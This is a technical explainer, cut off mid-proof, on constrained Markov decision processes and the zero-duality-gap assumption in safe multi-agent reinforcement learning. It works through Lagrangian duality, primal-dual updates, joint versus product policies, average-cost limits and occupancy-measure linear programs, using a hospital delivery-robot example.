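# Constrained Markov decision processes in safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the assumption of zero duality gap

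## Constrained decision problems, multipliers and teams of agents

In safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as warehouse robots, drones or cars, learn a task by trial and error while keeping some kind of harm within bounds. Researchers often write the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem in which the aim is to maximize expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs at or below fixed limits. The usual algorithms replace each limit with a penalty per unit of cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust the penalty during training. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the mainstream approach to constrained problems with cooperating agents. The approach assumes that the duality gap is zero, since only then does replacing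 limits with penalties leave the best attainable reward unchanged. The theorem cited for this assumption concerns a single decision-maker.

The single-agent model is older. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), the standard reference, deals with one controller that has several objectives. Its publisher, Routledge, gives short delays, few losses and high throughput as examples.

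### One decision-maker with a cost limit

A Markov decision process (MDP) can model a robot that delivers parcels inside a hospital. It has a set of states $S$ (where the robot is, what it carries, who is standing nearby), a set of actions $A$ (move, turn, wait), and transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$, which give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A reward $r(s,a)$ scores each step, for instance with points for a delivered parcel. A reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so the sum stays finite even if the robot never stops working.

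A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward that it earns on average:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A CMDP adds cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and cost limits $d_1,\dots,d_m$. Write $C_i(\pi)$ for the same discounted expectation with $c_i$ in place of $r$. If the robot's cost is 1 on any step with a collision and 0 otherwise, then $C(\pi)$ is its expected discounted number of collisions, and $d$ is its collision budget. The constrained problem is

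$$P^\star=\max_{\pi}\;V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i(\pi)\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

Sign conventions differ between papers. Chen and colleagues, for example, require safety scores to stay above a threshold; negating both the score and the threshold turns their constraint into the one above.

The budget applies to an average. Leaving the discount aside, a robot that hits somebody on every fifth delivery run meets a budget of 0.2 collisions per run. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise notes that constrained methods in general bound the expected cost of a policy, so individual violations remain possible.

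Suppose the robot's only important decision is which route to take from the depot. A short corridor full of people brings an expected discounted reward of 10 and 0.5 expected collisions. The long way round brings 6 and 0.1. The limit is 0.2 expected collisions, so always taking the corridor breaks it, while always taking the long way uses only half of it. If the robot takes the corridor with probability $x$, its expected reward is $6+4x$ and its expected number of collisions is $0.1+0.4x$. The limit therefore allows $x$ up to one quarter, and the best permitted reward is 7, which the robot can only reach by choosing its route at random. An ordinary finite MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not. This need for randomness becomes important once there is more than one robot.

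### Prices in place of limits

The Lagrangian takes the limits out of the constraints and puts them into the objective. It gives each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$, a price per unit of cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\big(C_i(\pi)-d_i\big).$$

The multiplier terms penalize a policy for exceeding its cost budget and reward it for staying below. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that fixing the multipliers leaves an unconstrained MDP with reward $r-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i$. The term $\sum_i\lambda_i d_i$ can be dropped because it is the same for every policy and doesn't affect which one is best. This formulation is computationally attractive because any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on the unconstrained problem.

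Now let $q(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ be the largest Lagrangian value attainable at given prices. This is the dual function. The dual problem is the search for the prices that make it as small as possible:

$$D^\star=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;q(\lambda).$$

For the hospital robot, each route's Lagrangian value is linear in the multiplier $\lambda$. It is $10-0.3\lambda$ for the corridor and $6+0.1\lambda$ for the long way. A random mixture of the routes has a value in between, so $q(\lambda)$ is the larger of these two values.

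| Price $\lambda$ | Corridor | Long way | Dual function $q(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

No entry in the last column is below 7, the best reward within the budget. That is no accident of the figures. Take any prices $\lambda\ge 0$ and any policy $\pi$ that respects the limits. Every $C_i(\pi)-d_i$ is then zero or negative, and so

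$$V(\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i\big(C_i(\pi)-d_i\big)=L(\pi,\lambda)\;\le\;q(\lambda).$$

Maximizing the left side over such policies and minimizing the right side over the multipliers gives $P^\star\le D^\star$, which is weak duality. Every choice of multipliers gives an upper bound on the reward a permitted policy can achieve, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the dual problem as the search for the tightest of these bounds.

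The duality gap is the difference $\Delta=D^\star-P^\star$. Under weak duality, it is never negative. Under strong duality, it is zero, as in the robot example, where $D^\star$ and $P^\star$ are both 7. If the gap is positive, even the best multipliers give a bound that no permitted policy reaches, so an algorithm that solves the dual problem exactly still doesn't solve the original one.

The two-line argument assumes nothing about transitions and holds for any class of policies, as long as both problems search the same class. Strong duality requires more specific conditions. The textbook proof relies on concavity, but expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, which is why *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) classes the CMDP as a nonconcave problem. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) nevertheless proved in *Constrained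 Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for a single agent if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limits.

The dual problem, by contrast, is convex whether or not there is a gap, because the Lagrangian is affine in $\lambda$ for each fixed policy and the maximum of affine functions is convex. It also has only one unknown per constraint, however large the set of states. Evaluating $q(\lambda)$ is difficult, though, because each value requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem.

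### The primal-dual loop

Primal-dual methods search for the policy and the prices together. Details vary a good deal, but the generic loop has three steps:

1. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with $r-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i$ as the reward.
2. Run the policy and measure its costs $C_i(\pi)$.
3. Change each multiplier to $\max\{0,\;\lambda_i+\eta\,(C_i(\pi)-d_i)\}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive step size.

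The multiplier rises while the cost is over its limit, falls while the cost is under it, and never drops below zero. A negative multiplier would reward the robot for collisions and break the weak duality argument. The third step amounts to gradient descent on the dual function $q$. At the policy $\pi$ that maximises the Lagrangian, the slope of $q$ in the direction of $\lambda_i$ is $-(C_i(\pi)-d_i)$, so moving against the slope means adding the excess cost to the multiplier.

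In the hospital example, with a multiplier that starts at 0 and a deliberately large step size of 10, the corridor is the better route at first. It exceeds the collision limit by 0.3, so the multiplier rises by 3 at each step until it reaches 12. At 12 the long way is better (7.2 against the corridor's 6.4). The long way is 0.1 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 1 at each step, to 11 and then to 10, where the two routes tie.

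Solving the MDP fully in the first step after every change to the multiplier takes a lot of computation. Many algorithms therefore make one small improvement to the policy and then one change to the multiplier, with the policy moving on a faster time-scale so that the multiplier is almost constant while the policy adapts. Paternain and colleagues compared the two extremes in a small grid world where an agent had to cross one of two bridges, earning 10 for reaching the goal and losing 1 for every step spent elsewhere. The shorter path led over an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved the first step exactly, the measured duality gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step instead (a small change of the policy in the direction that raises its estimated value), the gap shrank more slowly, and the accompanying theory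 guarantees only that it ends up near zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge either way. The experiment illustrates the mechanism, but it used a single agent with a table of states and four moves, so it is weak evidence about larger systems.

### Several agents

With $N$ agents, each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$, and the list $a=(a_1,\dots,a_N)$ is the joint action. Rewards, costs and transitions all depend on the joint action. For example, whether one robot collides depends on where the others go. If a central controller sees everything and picks the joint action, the team is a single decision-maker, and Amato notes that any single-agent method then applies in principle. But the set of joint actions is very large. Five robots with four moves each have $4^5=1{,}024$ joint actions.

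A joint policy, in the wide sense in which Chen and colleagues use the term, is any rule $\pi(a\mid s)$ that gives probabilities to joint actions. A product policy is a joint policy in which, given the state, each agent draws its own action independently:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a_i\mid s).$$

(Usage is not uniform. Amato's "joint policy" is a set of local policies, one for each agent, which makes it a product policy in the sense just defined.)

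The difference shows when two robots meet at a doorway with room for one. A joint policy can choose with equal probability which robot goes and which waits, so they never collide and each goes half of the time. If each robot instead tosses its own coin, as under a product policy, both enter the doorway a quarter of the time and both wait a quarter of the time. To reproduce the joint policy, the robots need shared randomness, meaning a random signal that all of them see, such as a traffic light with a random timer. The class of product policies is also much smaller. In each state, a joint policy for five robots with four moves each has 1,023 free probabilities, while a product policy has 15.

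Without cost limits, a team that shares a reward and sees the full state loses nothing by being restricted to product policies, because some optimal joint policy is deterministic and can be split into one policy per robot. With cost limits, the team may need to randomize, as at the depot, and a random joint policy cannot always be split this way. Chen and colleagues proved that the duality gap over product policies can therefore be positive.

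In a cooperative problem, all agents work for one team reward, which Chen and colleagues define as the average of the agents' individual rewards. If each agent instead pursues its own reward, the problem is a game, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) treats a cooperative constrained team as a game with identical interests and cites earlier proofs of convergence to Nash equilibria. Convergence to a Nash equilibrium is weaker than convergence to the best policy for the team, since two robots can settle on a poor arrangement that neither can improve alone.

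Costs can be defined for the whole team or for each agent. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for splitting joint constraints among agents, starts from one cost function for which all agents are responsible and one budget per episode. Amato describes an earlier formulation by Gu and colleagues in which the agents share a reward but each has its own cost function and threshold. For example, two delivery robots on a ward could share one collision budget or each have their own.

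So far every agent has seen the full state, but real robots have sensors with a limited view. The standard model for a cooperative team with such sensors is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent receives only its own observations and follows a policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is its own history of observations and actions. The history is useful because a single observation may not reveal enough. Many methods still drop it, and Amato warns that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. Even without cost limits, Dec-POMDPs are much harder to solve than MDPs. For finite problems with a fixed horizon, an MDP can be solved optimally in time polynomial in its size, while the Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which in practice means roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case.

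The most common way to train such teams is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use the true state, all agents' observations and their policies, information that no single agent will have later. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. This arrangement suits the primal-dual loop because a central learner can easily measure the team's total cost and set a shared multiplier, which would be hard for an agent acting alone.

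Definitions of the label differ, however. *ACPO* (2026), a paper on training agents in sequence, requires the policy to factorise fully across agents during both training and execution, and puts methods that train a joint policy and then distil it into separate ones in another category. Amato, who knows of no formal definition, includes methods that learn a central policy and decentralise it afterwards. The distinction matters for duality because the gap depends on the class of policies over which the algorithm maximises, and two methods with the same label may maximise over different classes.

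## Why safe multi-agent learning is often posed as a constrained decision process

Most methods for safe multi-agent learning start from the CMDP, whichever class of policies they search. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, write that current algorithms are largely based on it, and Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, call it the usual way to formalize a team task with a safety requirement. Both papers criticize the CMDP and propose a stricter alternative. The CMDP is popular for both technical and historical reasons.

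### From communication networks to robot teams

*Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of the planning literature by De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2021), traces work on single-agent constrained MDPs back past Altman's book, at least to Rossman in 1977 and Kallenberg in 1983. Communication networks became an important application. A network that carries voice, video and data on the same lines has to decide which calls to admit and how to divide the bandwidth, and each kind of traffic tolerates a different delay and loss rate. Altman, in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, describes contracts under which a network guarantees bounds on such quantities for a whole session, provided the sender keeps to its agreed rates. An engineer can turn such a bound directly into a cost limit, for example by maximizing throughput while keeping average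 delay below a stated number. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* credits Lazar, and Hsiao and Lazar, with early uses of CMDPs to maximize network throughput. The costs in these problems were averages and frequencies from the start, and one lost packet did little harm.

Game theorists extended the model to several decision-makers. Shimkin (1994), in *Stochastic Games with Average Cost Constraints*, put limits on a player's average costs and analysed games between two opponents where only one side has constraints. Altman and Shwartz (2000), in *Constrained Markov Games*, studied Nash equilibria under constraints. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, a recent paper on computing a stricter kind of equilibrium, traces the idea to them. Planning researchers focused more on teams. Dolgov and Durfee (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation and Policy Formulation in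 Loosely-Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, used a single constrained optimization problem to decide which agent gets which resources and what each agent should do with them.

Learning algorithms for teams came later. Li and Azizan list Safe Dec-PG, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian among those based on the CMDP. Gu and colleagues introduced the last two. In 2023, Zhao, Yang and colleagues used MACPO's theory to develop a simpler algorithm in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*.

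### The motives

A CMDP keeps the task and the harm in separate functions. The hospital from the earlier example can count parcels in $r$ and collisions in $c$, and check both numbers after a month of operation. A single combined score of 8 might mean eight clean deliveries or twelve deliveries with a few collisions. The separation helps whoever writes the specification or audits the result, but it does not give safety priority over the task, which Li and Azizan think a deployed system needs. Under a limit of 0.2 expected collisions, policies with 0.01 and 0.19 are equally acceptable, and the optimal policy will reach the limit whenever more collisions allow more reward. The separation also disappears during training in a primal-dual method, because the learner receives only the combined signal $r-\lambda c$.

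People also find a limit easier to choose than a penalty weight. The weight sets how much a collision counts against parcels delivered, so its effect depends on the scale of the reward. In the hospital example, a robot with a fixed penalty per collision switches from the crowded corridor to the longer route when the penalty passes 10. If the hospital doubles the points for every delivery, that threshold rises to 20, and a robot with a penalty of 15 goes back to using the corridor. The limit of 0.2 expected collisions still means the same thing after the points change.

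This argument is only partly right, because what a given limit allows depends on the discount factor. A robot that collides with constant probability $p$ at every step has an expected discounted cost of $p/(1-\gamma)$. A limit of 0.2 therefore allows one collision per 500 steps at $\gamma=0.99$, but one per 5,000 at $\gamma=0.999$. Discounting also gives late collisions less weight. At $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 500 adds less than 1% as much cost as one at the start. A designer who thinks in collisions per day has to convert that figure into a discounted limit, and may not want collisions late in the day to count for less.

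The third attraction is that ordinary algorithms can be reused once penalties for constrained quantities are included in the reward. De Nijs and colleagues describe a planning method by Yost and Washburn that does this. A central linear program sets a penalty per unit of each shared resource. Each agent then plans alone, with the penalty for its consumption subtracted from its reward, and sends its new policy to the centre. The program computes the best mix of all policies received so far, along with new penalties, and the process repeats until the penalties stop changing. The agents can plan in parallel, and each only has to solve an ordinary MDP in each round. The final mix is optimal among those that respect the resource limits in expectation.

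That method assumes that agents affect each other only through the resource. If the robots also get in each other's way, replacing the constraint with a penalty on resource use still leaves a multi-agent learning problem, with a huge joint action space and teammates whose behaviour changes during training.

Finally, the single-agent theory of CMDPs seems to carry over to teams. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already shown that there is no duality gap for a single controller, even with countably many states. A team's problem looks the same on paper, but that does not guarantee that the result still holds. Zhao and colleagues, for example, appeal to strong duality when they derive their multiplier update, but they apply it to the choice of one agent's next policy, close to its current one and with the other agents' policies given. This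 does not establish strong duality for the team's problem as a whole.

Other parts of the single-agent theory also fail to carry over to multiple agents. Altman and colleagues (2008), writing on constrained games with coupled costs, point out that an MDP has, under suitable conditions, an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, while equilibrium strategies in stochastic games may in general depend on the whole history of play. For cooperative teams, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, note that finding the global optimum over their parameterized policies is NP-hard in general, so they aim for a first-order stationary point, where no small change to the policies or multipliers brings a first-order improvement. Of the four motives, this one seems the weakest, at least for agents that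 act independently.

### Different problems under one name

Two papers can both say that they solve a constrained multi-agent problem and still differ in who bears the constraint. A shared cost gives the single inequality $C(\pi)\le d$, but separate costs for $N$ agents leave two natural choices:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i(\pi)\le d\qquad\text{or}\qquad C_i(\pi)\le d_i\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

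If all the limits $d_i$ equal $d$ and every agent meets its limit, the average does too, but the average can meet the limit even when some agents violate it. Ying and colleagues call the per-agent form "stricter and more interpretable".

The cost function can depend on all of the team's actions or only some of them. In Zhao and colleagues' problem, agent $i$'s cost depends on the state and its own action $a_i$, but not on the other agents' current actions. Those actions still matter because they influence the next state. They give the example of a car that runs a red light, which may not endanger anybody at once but disrupts traffic and creates hazards later. An agent can therefore keep its own costs low while raising everyone else's.

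The objective also varies. If each agent maximizes its own reward within its own limits, the problem is a constrained Markov game. The usual solution is a generalized Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy while still meeting the constraints. Which policies an agent can use depends on what the others do, because their behaviour affects its costs.

| Work | Objective | Constraints | What an agent observes when it acts |
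|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | One team reward | One or more limits per agent | The full state |
| Ying and colleagues | Average of the agents' own objectives | One limit per agent | The states of agents within a set number of links |
| *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* | Average of the agents' own rewards | One limit per agent | Its neighbours' states, plus estimates of their policy parameters |
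| De Nijs and colleagues | Sum of independent agents' rewards | Limits on the total use of shared resources | Its own state or the joint state, depending on the algorithm |

(The second and third papers state their constraints as lower bounds on a safety score.)

Ying and colleagues also allow objectives and constraints that are nonlinear functions of the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state-action pair. An ordinary expected reward or cost is a linear function of this measure.

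Separate limits for each agent make local learning harder because agent $i$'s action can affect agent $j$'s costs. The best change to agent $i$'s policy therefore depends on agent $j$'s multiplier, and in principle on everyone's. The distributed primal-dual paper reasonably treats these multipliers as sensitive, because a high multiplier suggests that an agent is having trouble staying within its limit. The paper's algorithm shares the true values only with immediate neighbours, and each agent estimates the rest.

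De Nijs and colleagues classify problems by other criteria. Constraints can be hard, meaning they must hold in every possible outcome, or soft, meaning they need to hold only in expectation. They can apply to a budget for the whole run or to each instant separately, and they can concern one resource or several. Problems also differ in whether the agents can communicate reliably while they act and whether they see the full state. In these terms, a CMDP with a limit on total cost has a soft budget constraint.

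The taxonomy also explains part of the appeal of soft constraints. With soft constraints, a planner can combine the models of independent agents into one linear program and solve it in time polynomial in the number of agents. The agents can then act without communicating. To guarantee a hard constraint without communication, each agent must be given a fixed share of the resource in advance, large enough for its worst case, and part of that share may go unused.

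The survey covers only agents whose rewards and transitions are independent apart from the shared resource. Electric cars that charge from the same cable meet this condition. Robots that share a doorway with room for one also meet it, as long as they never collide, because the doorway can be treated as a resource with a capacity of one at each instant. If one robot can push another off course, their transitions depend on each other and the small linear program no longer describes them.

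### Fixed penalties and shields

The simplest alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty $w$ per unit of cost from the reward. Suppose that a policy maximizes $V-wC$ and has cost $k$. No policy with cost $k$ or less can earn a higher reward, since it would then also have a higher score. So the policy is optimal for the limit $k$, but the designer learns $k$ only after training. In the hospital robot example, every penalty below 10 gives 0.5 expected collisions and every penalty above 10 gives 0.1, so no penalty makes the permitted 0.2 the only best outcome. Zhang and colleagues report a similar dilemma from practice. In tasks that allow no violation at all, small penalties led to policies that broke the constraint, and large ones led to poor task performance. They were promoting their own method, so this evidence is useful but not disinterested, and we can infer little from it about moderate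 limits.

A shield, or safety filter, works on actions instead of rewards. It checks each action the learned policy chooses and blocks or replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. At the doorway, a shield could stop a robot from entering while another is inside. Designers often build the shield before learning begins, so its safety guarantee covers training as well as deployment, which Zhang and colleagues consider an advantage. A CMDP learner has no such protection during training because it has to run a policy to find out its constraint cost.

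To block the right actions, the hospital would need to know the robots' braking distances and how people in the corridor may move. Zhao and colleagues observe that many of these methods are specific to robotics and rely on assumptions about the state space and the dynamics. According to Zhang and colleagues, the expertise needed for a valid shield is hard to acquire for one agent and harder for several, and methods that construct shields automatically scale badly. They also warn of deadlocks. Two shielded robots at a doorway may each give way to the other forever, staying safe but never making their deliveries.

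| Approach | What the designer supplies | What an exact solution or a valid shield secures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | A weight per unit of cost | The best reward for a level of cost that nobody chose in advance |
| CMDP | A cost function and a limit | An expected cost within the limit, in the environment used for training |
| Shield | A rule or model that identifies unsafe actions | No unsafe state in training or in use, as long as the rule or model is correct |

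The CMDP approach requires less prior knowledge than a shield because agents can learn from samples, but its safety guarantee is weaker. A designer can also combine the two, for instance by using a shield to prevent collisions and a CMDP constraint to limit energy use.

### What a limit on the average permits

Two delivery robots might each have a limit of 0.2 expected collisions per run, ignoring the discount. The first robot, as before, bumps into one person on every fifth run. The second has no collisions on 99 runs out of 100, but on the remaining run a blocked sensor sends it through a full waiting area, where it hits 20 people. Both robots average 0.2 collisions per run, so they count as equally safe in the CMDP. If the second robot delivers slightly faster, it is the better solution under the CMDP.

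A limit on the average cost still restricts single runs to some extent. If costs are never negative, then by Markov's inequality the probability of a cost of at least $k$ is no more than the expected cost divided by $k$. A limit of 0.2 therefore caps the chance of one or more collisions at 20% and the chance of 20 or more at 1%. The two robots reach these bounds exactly, so the limit alone can't guarantee lower probabilities.

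The hospital could change the cost function to count only the first collision in each run, if the state records whether one has already happened. The expected cost would then be the probability that a run has any collision. But by this measure the second robot scores 0.01 and the first 0.2, so the second looks twenty times safer even though its bad runs are more serious.

Averaging over a team can also hide uneven risk. Suppose that five hospital robots share a limit of 0.2 expected collisions per robot, averaged over the team. If four of them have 0.05 each and the fifth has 0.8, the average is 0.2, so the team complies even though one robot has four times that figure. If that robot always serves the same ward, the other robots' better records don't help the patients there. A limit of 0.2 for each robot would rule this out, but it would still allow all five robots to have their 0.2 expected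 collisions on that ward, because it restricts the harm each robot causes rather than the harm each ward suffers. Protecting the ward requires a cost function that measures collisions there.

Defenders of the CMDP can reply that some constraints really do apply to averages. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* considers a transmitter that must balance average power against average queue length, and the distributed primal-dual paper gives each wireless node a transmission budget. De Nijs and colleagues give other examples. An electricity cable heats up when it briefly carries too much current, but this does no harm if the load soon returns to normal. An advertiser who repeats a campaign many times may reasonably care about average spending. In maintenance, several major defects may be so unlikely to appear at once that planning for the worst case would be far too cautious.

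Limiting average resource use can be easier to defend when there are many agents. *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs* uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability that a team exceeds its resource limit. For example, 100 cars might each independently draw either one unit of power or none from a cable with a capacity of 60. If the plan aims for an average total of 45 units, the chance of an overload is at most $e^{-4.5}$, or about 1.1%. With five cars, a capacity of 3 and an average of 2.25, the proportions are the same but the bound is about 80%, which is nearly useless. Safe multi-agent learning often involves teams this small and agents that are far from independent.

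Energy, bandwidth or wear therefore counts as an average only if a saving at one time can make up for an excess at another. An electricity bill works this way, and so may the gradual wear of a motor. A drone's battery doesn't, because low consumption on yesterday's flight won't keep it in the air today. Bandwidth can be limited in either way. De Nijs and colleagues list it among the resources with a limit at every instant, while a monthly data allowance is a budget. Collisions with people shouldn't be treated as an average, because avoiding them one day doesn't make up for hitting someone the next.

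## Why a single decision-maker faces no duality gap

The textbook proof of strong duality does not apply to a CMDP, because averaging two policies can give less than the average of their rewards, and the average of two permitted policies may not be permitted. Suppose the hospital robot passes two junctions and reaches the pharmacy only if it turns left at both. If it turns left with probability $x$ at the first junction and $y$ at the second, it reaches the pharmacy with probability $xy$. It always arrives if $x=y=1$ and never arrives if $x=y=0$, so the average of these two probabilities is a half. Under the policy halfway between them, $x=y=1/2$, it arrives only a quarter of the time.

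Now suppose that every trip to the pharmacy causes one collision, and that the limit is 0.1 expected collisions. With $x=1$ and $y=0$, or $x=0$ and $y=1$, the robot never reaches the pharmacy, so it has no collisions and both policies are permitted. Halfway between them, at $x=y=0.5$, the robot has 0.25 expected collisions and breaks the limit.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a small deterministic MDP to prove that value is not concave in the policy, even without cost limits. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* gives a CMDP in which the set of permitted policies isn't convex either. The gap is still zero because two policies can be averaged in a different way that also averages their rewards and costs.

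### Occupancy measures

In symbols, a policy's occupancy measure, its discounted share of time in each state-action pair, is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Each share can also be read as a probability. If every run ended with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ would be the chance that the robot took action $a$ in state $s$ on its last step.

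Expected reward and expected cost depend on the policy only through these shares:

$$V(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a),\qquad C_i(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}c_i(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a).$$

Both expressions are linear in $\rho_\pi$, because the products of probabilities, such as $xy$ at the two junctions, are now contained in the measure.

Not every list of shares is possible, since a robot can't spend time in a room without having entered it. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that a run starts in state $s$. The robot is in state $s'$ at time 0 with probability $\mu(s')$, and at any later time only if it was in some state $s$ one step earlier and took an action $a$ that led to $s'$. Weighting each time by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and adding up gives one flow equation for each state:

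$$\sum_a\rho(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a),\qquad \rho\ge 0.$$

Every occupancy measure satisfies these equations. The converse also holds, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes: any non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy. To find that policy, divide the share of each action by the total share of its state:

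$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

The robot never reaches a state whose total share is zero, so any action will do there. To show that the recovered policy has occupancy measure $\rho$, we hold the policy fixed and treat the states' total shares as unknowns. The flow equations then have exactly one solution because $\gamma$ is below 1. The totals from $\rho$ and the policy's true totals both solve these equations, so they are equal.

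The flow equations are linear, so a weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. The set of occupancy measures is therefore convex, and for any two policies there is a third policy whose reward and costs are the weighted averages of theirs.

Averaging the occupancy measures of the always-left and always-right robots gives a different policy from averaging their action probabilities. Half of the runs reach the second junction, and all of those turn left there, so the recovered policy turns left with probability 1/2 at the first junction and probability 1 at the second. It therefore reaches the pharmacy half of the time, which matches the average of the two robots' success rates. Averaging the action probabilities gave the wrong result because it counted the always-right robot's choice at the second junction, which that robot never reaches.

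The robot could get the same result by tossing a coin at the start of each run and following one of the two policies throughout, but it would then have to remember how the coin landed. The recovered policy needs no memory, and memory would not have helped, because the flow equations also hold for policies that depend on the past.

### The constrained problem as a linear program

When the unknowns are occupancy measures, the CMDP becomes a linear program, meaning its objective and constraints are linear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this step to Altman's 1999 book.

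$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\rho(s,a)\quad\text{subject to the flow equations and}\quad\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}c_i(s,a)\rho(s,a)\le d_i .$$

The program has one unknown for each state-action pair, one equation for each state and one inequality for each cost limit. This count limits how much an optimal policy needs to randomize. A linear program with an optimum has one at a corner of its feasible set, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of equations plus the number of cost limits that hold with equality. Each visited state needs at least one positive unknown, which leaves at most $m$ for additional actions. With a single limit, some optimal policy therefore randomizes in at most one state, as the delivery robot did at the depot.

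Every linear program has a dual program. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes it out for the CMDP, and with costs in place of safety scores it reads

$$\min_{W,\;\lambda\ge 0}\;\sum_s\mu(s)W(s)+\sum_i\lambda_i d_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad W(s)\ge r(s,a)-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)W(s')$$

for every state and action. Hold the prices $\lambda$ fixed for a moment. The smallest $W$ that satisfies the inequalities is then the best value attainable from each state when the reward is $r-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i$. The objective equals the dual function $q(\lambda)$, and minimizing over the prices as well gives $D^\star$. So the dual of the linear program and the dual problem from the Lagrangian are the same problem.

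A linear program with a feasible point and a bounded objective has the same optimal value as its dual, and both attain it. With finitely many states and actions, the discounted reward is always bounded, so $P^\star=D^\star$ whenever at least one policy satisfies the limits. The argument does not require a policy that stays strictly below them.

### A risky and a safe action

In an invented example with one state, an agent repeatedly chooses between a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0. Reward and cost are averaged per step to avoid factors of $1-\gamma$, and the average cost may not exceed 0.25. If the agent takes the risky action a fraction $x$ of the time, its average reward and average cost are both $x$. The best permitted reward is therefore 0.25, at $x=0.25$.

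The Lagrangian is $x-\lambda(x-0.25)$. For a fixed price it is linear in $x$, so its maximum lies at $x=1$ or $x=0$:

$$q(\lambda)=\max\{\,1-0.75\lambda,\;\;0.25\lambda\,\}.$$

As $\lambda$ increases, the first expression decreases and the second increases. They meet at $\lambda=1$, where the dual function reaches its minimum of 0.25. This equals the highest permitted reward.

When the Lagrange multiplier is 1, the penalty cancels the risky action's reward. Every $x$ between 0 and 1 then gives the same Lagrangian value, and the dual function has a kink there. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the dual function may not be differentiable when several policies maximize the Lagrangian, which makes it harder to minimize by gradient methods. Because every $x$ maximizes the Lagrangian here, the optimal multiplier alone doesn't determine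 the solution $x=0.25$.

### The proof by moving the limits

Paternain and colleagues needed an argument that also works for continuous states and actions, such as positions and motor torques. Their proof looks at how the best reward changes when the limits move. Write $u=(u_1,\dots,u_m)$ for any set of limits and define the perturbation function

$$v(u)=\max_\pi\;V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i(\pi)\le u_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m,$$

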